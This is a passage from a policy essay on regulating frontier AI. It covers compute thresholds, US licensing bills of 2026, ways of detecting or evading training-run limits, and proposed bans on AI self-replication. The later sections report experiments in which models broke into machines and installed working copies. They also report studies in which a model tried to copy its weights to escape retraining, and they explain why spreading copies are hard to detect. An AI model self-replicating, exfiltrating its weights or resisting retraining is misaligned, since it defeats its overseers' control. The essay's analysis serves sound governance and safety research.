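The sponsors of the June draft replaced it in July with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but its main duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least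 $10 billion, would also need an assessment by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers themselves would not need a licence. The department could still issue emergency orders suspending a model, even one that a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a forum post.

Disclosure has become the usual approach partly because politicians lost interest in licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, and describes a later consensus around published safety frameworks. In 2026 licensing returned, first through executive action and then in bills.

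### Permission to release a model

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute.

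The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had already noted doubts about what counted as a frontier model and whether the system was really voluntary. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. AI developers outside the government's discussions have no equivalent of the drug schedules, which a drug company can check to see whether a substance is listed.

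The June episode shows that a government can quickly stop the release of a model controlled by a known domestic company. It provides little evidence on whether a government could find a company that hides its work, because Anthropic had itself announced Mythos two months earlier.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would put release controls into law (news release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release. Independent organisations would do the testing.

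The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

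### Permission to train

The SAFE draft also comes closest to a production quota. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on development inputs such as compute. In effect, CAISI could cap the size of a training run. Hashim and colleagues think it could also ban fully automated AI research.

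The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go further. Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. Their summary proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's bans and pauses, and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, but it gives no training threshold and does not define the "advanced AI development" that the bill would pause.

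| Measure | What brings a model under it | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, risk duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure | Starts January 2027 |
| US release framework | Unpublished | Approval in practice | Operating |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with spending tiers | Disclosure, audits, emergency orders | Bill |
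| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Testing, power to block release, possible limits on development | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | Ban, and a pause on development | Announced |

### What a large run needs

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and rents for $2 an hour, the run needs 14 megawatts of power and costs about $14 million. Buying the chips at the prices in the Supermicro case would cost roughly $175 million, but the owner could use them again.

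Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate the size of current frontier runs. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that trend continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

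| Run | H100s | Duration | Power | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts | $140 million |
| 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 million | 101 days | 1.4 gigawatts | $4.9 billion |

Newer chips would use less power for the same work, and the costs exclude staff and failed experiments, but the rows differ so much that even considerable errors would not change the comparison. Thousands of companies and most governments could afford a run at the EU threshold, and its 14-megawatt power demand would not stand out among ordinary data centres. A developer willing to wait could also use the same 10,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

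Hardly anyone could carry out the largest training run at a secret site, because it needs more electricity than a typical nuclear reactor supplies. Even if one developer controlled every chip smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the run would take five months, on Epoch AI's central estimate. A company that already owns a giant data centre could more easily do the training there, at a known site, and tell the regulator that the chips were serving customers. At this scale, inspectors would need to find out how the chips in a known data centre were being used, much as the DEA had to work out which licensed pharmacies were supplying addicts.

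Fines would have little effect on a developer of that size. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting through a 101-day run would cost up to $101 million, about 2 per cent of the chip rental. The power to shut down the run or prosecute executives would be a stronger deterrent.

### Detecting a run with existing records

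Chip purchases are the earliest sign of a large run. Nvidia and its distributors know who first bought the chips, but no government keeps a complete register of who owns them now. The Center for a New American Security's proposal to report every resale would help create one. Reporting would work better for a training ban than for export controls, because most owners would have bought their chips legally and have little reason to hide them.

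Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. They need this information to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari rates such monitoring as deployable now. However, it does not cover companies that own their chips, and it does not show what a customer is doing at another provider.

Software can also look for signs of training in a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. In tests, it identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That could still produce many false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it performs when a customer tries to disguise the work.

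Electricity meters and satellite images can reveal large data centres. Researchers outside government already estimate the capacity of big sites from satellite images and building permits, and infrared cameras can detect the sites' heat. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The 10²⁵ FLOP run in the example would use about 336,000 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly a hundred times as much. But a climate simulation can use as much electricity, and no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

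Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would avoid this problem by halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Officials can easily see whether somebody is building a data centre. However, companies could keep training models at existing sites, and those that wanted new data centres for other purposes would have to wait too.

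Auditors and employees could tell a regulator what the chips are doing. Outside audits are only starting to become compulsory. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can compare a company's research plans with its computing records, but only if the auditor knows the company exists. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers. A frontier run involves many engineers, so secrecy would depend on all of them staying silent. A small team in a country without such protection would be much harder to expose.

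### Identity checks and licensed chips

Cloud providers could check who their large customers are, as banks do. They would verify the customer's owners, senior staff and stated purpose. A 2023 American executive order called for such checks on foreign customers, but it is no longer in force. Ansari expects a working system to be possible soon, although providers would have to share information to catch a customer who split a training run among several of them.

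Under one proposal, providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without needing to read the customer's code or data. The EU threshold corresponds to about 6.9 million H100-hours, so a warning at half that level would come after two weeks in the example.

The details of a reporting rule can leave large gaps. The 2023 order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100's theoretical maximum is about 10¹⁵, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach that limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips, which can reach the EU threshold in a month, would have fallen far below the reporting limit.

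Licences built into chips are still only designs. In one version, each chip would have a usage allowance and would stop working when it ran out, unless the owner had obtained a new digital licence. This would give the regulator power over chips after their sale, including those smuggled abroad. The 10,000 small security circuits on each chip would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

H100s already contain counters that record the chip's operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them through the chip's internal software. A separate security processor in a sealed case would be safer, but nobody has published a working prototype or shown how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began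 now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then China may be making advanced chips without foreign machines, and Beijing would have to require the same controls in those chips.

Within a few years, a government could therefore use purchase records, cloud billing data, power monitoring and audits to supervise the largest developers. It could not yet rely on any of these methods to find a determined developer training just above 10²⁵ FLOP on its own chips.

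### Getting the same capability below the threshold

A developer can produce a more capable model without exceeding the threshold in any single run, for example by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. If the law counted only the latest run, a developer who used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original model and another 6 × 10²⁴ to improve it would stay below the EU threshold both times, even though the total was 1.2 × 10²⁵. Enlarging a smaller model and continuing to train it raises the same problem.

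The *FRONTIER Act* adds the compute used in the original run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. This rule is straightforward if one company does all the work, but it is less clear how it would apply to a company that modifies another developer's open-weight model, particularly if neither company knows exactly how much compute went into the original.

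Distillation makes training compute harder to count. A developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, giving it some of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger R1 model. A regulator could add the larger model's compute to the small model's total, but then almost any small model trained on a leading chatbot's answers might need a licence. If the regulator left that compute out, the total would omit computation that contributed to the small model's abilities.

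Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it use more computation on each question, to work through more steps or compare several attempts. This computation does not add to the training total. A test that gives the model only a few minutes may therefore miss what it can do for a customer who pays for a week of computing.

Companies can also split a run across sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own fast network. Training over ordinary internet connections is much more limited. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The model processed a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per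 cent of the EU threshold.

Late in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading centralised ones, but were growing about 20-fold a year. If that rate holds and frontier compute grows fourfold a year, the gap would close in a little over four years. The growth may well slow before then, because the projects started tiny and slow connections are still an obstacle. Splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips needed, so it would weaken checks on individual buildings and cloud accounts more than it would weaken a register of chip owners.

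### Falling compute needs

Better training methods could undermine a fixed compute threshold even if every developer obeyed the law. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years; across the range, the same drop would take from about 17 months to almost four years. These figures come from past language models and may not apply to every dangerous skill, but they suggest a threshold needs frequent revision.

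Legislators disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. One group of researchers cited by Ansari recommends raising the EU figure to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically, because ordinary training runs are growing and bring more models under the rules each year. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, but if the aim is to control a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce.

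The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* would require officials to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when they set the threshold, but would allow them only to raise it. A model with the same dangerous abilities as one covered in 2026 could therefore fall outside the law in 2029 because its developer had used a better method.

MDMA producers kept making the same drug by switching to chemicals that were not yet listed, and AI developers could use these routes to keep producing the same abilities without crossing the threshold. But suppliers designed most of the new precursors to avoid control, while AI developers would look for cheaper training methods even if no threshold existed. Regulators therefore cannot expect evasion to slow down when enforcement improves.

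### Defining a model by what it can do

China responded to small changes in the fentanyl molecule by controlling a whole class of related structures. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule covering every model with a certain ability, regardless of how its developer trained it. It would close the loopholes for distillation, fine-tuning and more efficient training.

The Sanders–Casar summary takes this approach. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is hard to apply in advance because nobody can reliably tell from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do. A chemist, by contrast, can check a drawing of a molecule against the Chinese rule before anyone makes it.

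A capability rule would therefore work more like the American analogue law, with a court deciding after the fact whether it covered a particular model. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent a model from being built, particularly a law that carries a 20-year prison sentence. Prosecutors could have a strong case against executives who announced that they were building superintelligence, but they would have a much weaker one against a company that said its model had turned out more capable than it expected.

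An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, combined the two approaches. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were also either broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. The commerce secretary would have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years. But because a model had to meet both conditions, a dangerous model below the compute threshold would not have been covered.

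Compute thresholds would be more useful before training, and capability tests after it. A developer can calculate the size of a run before it starts, so a compute threshold can determine who needs permission to train. Tests of the finished model can then determine whether the developer may use or release it. Testing models below the threshold when someone has reason to suspect them would catch some that the threshold missed, but only after they had been trained.

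### Vague rules, captured regulators and lost benefits

Critics argue that much of the proposed legislation is too vague to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a term whose definition officials had still not settled four years after it appeared in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The safety tests are also immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that researchers cannot yet say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe.

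That article nevertheless supports the FRONTIER Act, because licensed verifiers would have a reason to invest in better tests. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, similarly argues that verifiers can update their methods more easily than Congress can rewrite technical standards. This is a fair reply, but verifiers would still have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, as the July text requires, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either. A training threshold avoids most of this vagueness, since an inspector only has to establish how much compute a developer used.

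Another concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it. Opponents called the June federal draft a "giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers became public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

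Licensing could also protect established companies if newcomers could not afford the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers partly address this problem by placing the heaviest duties on companies that have already spent $10 billion. The July text bars developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other, but it lets developers pay the auditors who check their compliance, so an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The safeguard for licensed verifiers is stronger, because they could lose their licences if the models they approved turned out to be unsafe.

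The government may also abuse its power. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor that he or his family had invested in release its own, or that an administration could secretly demand control over a model's output. It accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Courts can delay urgent action, though the delay in the Cardinal Health case was short.

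The potential loss of useful technology is the hardest drawback to measure. A pause on advanced development would delay medical and scientific models along with dangerous ones. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* replies that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. It also says that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. Renting the chips for one training run at the EU threshold would cost roughly the same amount.

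An underfunded licensing agency would either delay every application or approve models it had not examined properly. The framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. This would prevent agency delays from keeping a useful product from the public, but it would also make approval automatic whenever the agency had too much work. For a training licence, it would be safer to make the developer wait for a decision and to employ enough inspectors to keep the wait short.

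## Banning AI self-replication

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but running a copy of a smaller trained model may take only one or two. Enforcers of a ban on self-replication, also called autonomous replication, would therefore lack most of the signs that could reveal a large training run. Scientists and campaigners have proposed several such bans since 2024, but no government appears to have enacted one.

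### The wording of the proposals

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an early version of the proposed ban that later campaigners cite. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, includes the rule that "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" unless a human explicitly approves and assists. The rule also covers an AI system that creates new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Read literally, it would restrict far more than runaway copies. A company's AI agents could build its next model only if people both approved the work and helped with it.

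The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that developers should demonstrate this to their own national authorities. Countries could enforce the standards by making market access depend on compliance.

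The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. One of its example red lines would prohibit developing or deploying "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. The organisers do not endorse any specific red line and expect scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions.

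Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and a possible international institution, but did not mention self-replication. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Three days later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), organisers of the Global Call were still asking governments to open negotiations. Their main demand had become a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The first commitment in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, was to a common framework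 for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule, though it does not make replication an offence in itself. The preamble to its AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as a possible systemic risk, which brings them under the Act's risk-assessment duties. An accompanying voluntary code of practice covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The code treats this mainly as a security failure, like theft by an employee, and commits signatories to guard against it and report serious breaches within five days.

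The Global Call's organisers cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as evidence that red lines are already in use, but both companies have loosened their policies on self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy once listed self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

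### Three offences in one ban

World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes between red lines on how people use AI and red lines on what AI systems do autonomously, and gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of behaviour to prohibit. Courts can punish only people and organisations, so legislators would have to write a rule about AI behaviour as a duty on one of them. They could prohibit building a system that can replicate itself, instructing a system to replicate, or failing to prevent replication.

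The Beijing statement and the Global Call focus on the ability to self-replicate, so the offence would be building a system that has it. This ability is hard to define because replication mostly uses skills that customers pay for, such as copying files, installing software and managing servers. It also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act on a computer. A model might fail with one harness and succeed with another that somebody else wrote a year later. Legislators would have to choose a test and a pass mark. Several models that anyone can download have already succeeded in some tests, so a strict standard would make them illegal, but a lenient one would permit systems that sometimes replicate.

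Instructing a system to replicate is closer to drug trafficking, because prosecutors can prove a person's intent. Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, so a new offence would matter mainly when the copying involved no intrusion. It would need exemptions for cloud services, which routinely start more copies of a model when demand rises, and for safety researchers, who have to ask models to replicate to test them. A licence for such research could resemble the federal approval that American scientists need to work with Schedule I drugs.

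Some self-replication would be neither ordered by an operator nor entirely accidental. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ask an agent to keep a service running as demand changes, then see whether it copies itself. Copying would serve that goal, but the researchers do not tell the agent to do it. A prosecutor would struggle to show that an operator who gave the same instruction intended the agent to copy itself.

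Under an offence of failing to prevent replication, the government would have to prove only that a company had neglected precautions the law required, not that anyone wanted the system to spread. American drug law already holds registered firms to a similar standard. This offence is the most practical of the three because it applies to known companies before anything goes wrong. Regulators would have to specify the precautions, though, so that companies knew what to do.

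### Scores on the component skills

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, created a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. The tests cover four areas of replication: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping that copy running. Tasks include buying computing time from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial firms use.

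The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Air and colleagues report that in 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

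These scores overstate the chance of completing the whole process. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The real stages are not independent, and models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are also simplified. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to do so without prompting.

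### The Fudan experiments

A few months before RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that systems based on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had already made working copies of themselves. The researchers warned that such systems might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against humans. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argued that earlier evaluations had missed this ability to self-replicate because they tested separate skills instead of the complete task.

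Testing the complete task was an improvement, but the Fudan researchers made an important part of it easy. As Air and colleagues point out, the agent already had direct access to the machine where it would put the copy. Under those conditions, one model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. This shows that a fairly small model could do the routine system administration needed to install and start a copy of itself when nobody tried to stop it, but not that it could acquire a machine, pay for it or stay on it after the owner noticed.

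Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, used a stricter definition that also required a copy to persist and work in different computing environments. They found "significant obstacles" in both open-weight and proprietary models, including difficulty keeping track of information over a long task. The Fudan group was therefore right that models could copy themselves in 2024, but its warning about an uncontrolled population went well beyond what its experiments had tested.

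### Replication across a network in 2026

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Palisade, published the first experiments in which an AI model had to both break into a machine and set up a complete copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table gives results for the first target, with and without the runs in which the model refused the task.

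| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

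The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install a copy of Alibaba's largest Qwen model rather than copy themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights stay on company servers. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 could spread a different model. A ban on systems that "copy themselves" might not cover this, and even the Beijing statement would not clearly cover it, because the Qwen model was less capable than the Claude model that installed it.

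The Qwen models copied themselves. In a further experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in two hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. The researchers gave each a single simple weakness and no other defences, and told the agent where to find it. Each target also had a graphics processor large enough to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent.

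Progress between versions is more informative than any single score. Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months on the same test, and one Qwen model rose from zero to 13 per cent between versions of the same size. The newest models would probably do better. Legislators can no longer assume that models the public can obtain are unable to replicate, although the experiments do not show that an AI system could now spread widely against ordinary security.

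### Whether models try without being told

All the agents in the Palisade experiments were following instructions, and a model that can replicate will not necessarily attempt it. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have found attempts under particular conditions. In one study that Air and colleagues review, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and faced operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison condition.

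Researchers designed these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. They are more relevant to how the offence should be defined. If replication can result from an operator's goal or a quirk of training, a law that only bans instructing an AI to replicate would miss some cases. People are still the more immediate concern, because a criminal who wants self-spreading software can ask an AI for it.

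### What a copy needs

A replicating system needs model weights, computing power, a way to obtain that power, and a networked host machine to run on. Different organisations control each of these.

| Need | Who can refuse | When refusal is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | After theft or public release |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and owners of hardware | When an intruder controls the hardware |
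| Money or accounts | Banks, payment firms and cloud companies | When the system needs to buy nothing |
| Host | Data-centre and network operators | When the owner wants the copy to run |

After developers, cloud companies are the best placed to control AI self-replication. They can check identities, cut off customers and switch off machines within minutes, and their contracts already let them do so. A replication law could require them to investigate signs of unauthorised copies, just as drug distributors must investigate suspicious orders. They would also need permission to share warnings, since a copy removed by one provider might keep running at another.

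Payment controls matter only if the system has to pay for computing power. The smaller Qwen models in the Palisade experiments ran on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A month of continuous use would cost about $700 to $1,500, too little to stand out among ordinary cloud bills. A system running on a hacked machine would pay nothing and never open an account, so identity checks would not stop it either. The only remaining barrier would be the security of the machine's owner, which may be a university or small company that doesn't know about replication rules.

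The hardware requirement helps enforcers somewhat, since most computers cannot run a capable model. But the largest Qwen model in the experiments needed only two H100s. Reaching the EU training threshold in a month would take 5,000 times as many. Chip tracking could find a missing shipment of thousands of chips, but it would not show what a legally owned pair was doing.

Copying a model leaves traces, including very large file transfers and unusual activity on graphics processors, but detection is difficult because AI companies move and run large models all the time. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 security report. At one copy an hour, a chain of copies could move 240 times in ten days if it kept finding suitable machines. It would probably run out of easy targets long before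 that, but investigators would still have several copies to find by the time they learned of the first.

An AI can also copy itself faster than the law requires companies to report incidents. Even New York's 72-hour reporting limit leaves time for dozens of copies. A useful replication law would require a company to alert hosts immediately and let the company file the full report later.

### When the weights are public

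A developer that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model, close accounts and change its safeguards. None of this works after it publishes the weights. The AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off separate monitoring software. The developer also cannot later fix a weakness in copies it does not host.

Deleting the model from its original download site would not recover copies that people have already downloaded. A government that discovers a dangerous ability a year after release can restrict future versions, but anyone who kept the old file can still use it.

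The models that copied themselves in the 2026 experiments and the harnesses that ran them were already public. Qwen3.6-27B scored 33 per cent, the same as GPT-5.4, a much more expensive proprietary model. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones on general tests. If replication skills followed the same pattern, open models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared between June and October 2026. This extrapolation suggests that a ban on releasing models able to replicate would have had to begin before now to keep them from the public.

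Developers might be able to keep a model from learning harmful skills by leaving certain harmful material out of its training data. The institute reports early evidence that this can work while preserving useful skills. It may work better for biology than for replication, because a coding assistant doesn't need papers on dangerous viruses but would be of little use to programmers if it knew nothing about servers, networks or installing software.

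Publishing weights lets outside researchers examine the models, lets small companies adapt them, and makes users less dependent on a few large developers. The danger from any one release may also shrink as security improves, since a model from 2026 might fail against the defences of 2030. But many organisations are slow to update their machines, and newer open models will keep arriving. Once a model's weights are public, access to them can never be fully restricted again, so enforcing a replication ban depends on the companies and people who own suitable hardware.

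### Lessons from online drug markets

Police have long dealt with illegal online services that reappear elsewhere on the internet after being closed. Online drug markets hide their location and usually take payment in cryptocurrency. The American authorities closed Silk Road, the first large such market, in October 2013 and arrested its operator. A successor with the same name opened about a month later. In November 2014 police in the United States and Europe closed that site and several others in Operation Onymous, but some of the largest competing markets stayed open.

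*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used Bitcoin transactions to measure how trade changed after dark web markets closed. The data covered 31 large markets between 2013 and 2019. Of these, 24 closed abruptly because of police raids or scams by their operators. The total value of trade fell only temporarily, and transactions by individual users showed that they moved quickly to markets that were still open.

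This is strong evidence of displacement because it comes from tracing payments rather than from what sellers said. It does not show whether police raids and scams affect migration differently. Buyers may choose their next market more carefully after a scam, while some may stop buying altogether after a raid. The average for all closures could therefore understate the effect of certain police operations.

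The 2017 police operation against the darknet markets AlphaBay and Hansa was meant to make it dangerous for users to move from one market to another. Dutch police secretly took over Hansa in June and kept it running. When AlphaBay, then the largest market, disappeared in early July, many of its users moved to Hansa, where police were collecting their messages and delivery addresses. The police closed Hansa later that month and announced what they had done.

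Unlike an ordinary closure, the Hansa operation gave users reason to suspect the next site too, since police might already be running it. Sellers had to worry that investigators had linked their old accounts to their real identities, and the good reputation that made an account valuable could now help police trace it. The operation probably damaged trust more than either of the earlier ones.

The operation that closed Hansa was meant to destroy confidence in replacement markets, but it did not stop people from moving again. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) counted posts about the markets in online forums. Posts about Dream Market, another market, peaked a week after Hansa closed, which suggests that many users had gone there. Posts are a poor measure of sales, because frightened users may discuss a market without buying anything, but the timing shows that interest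 in a replacement recovered within days.

A self-replicating AI system would be harder to shut down than a drug market in one respect. A drug market has to advertise an address to attract customers, and police can find it too. Software that spreads by itself needs no customers, and each copy may be on a different machine, so removing one would not stop any others already running elsewhere. Investigators might learn more by isolating a copy and observing it, as the Dutch police did with Hansa, but only if they could keep it from spreading. They would also have no trust to undermine unless people were helping the system.

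### Whom penalties can deter

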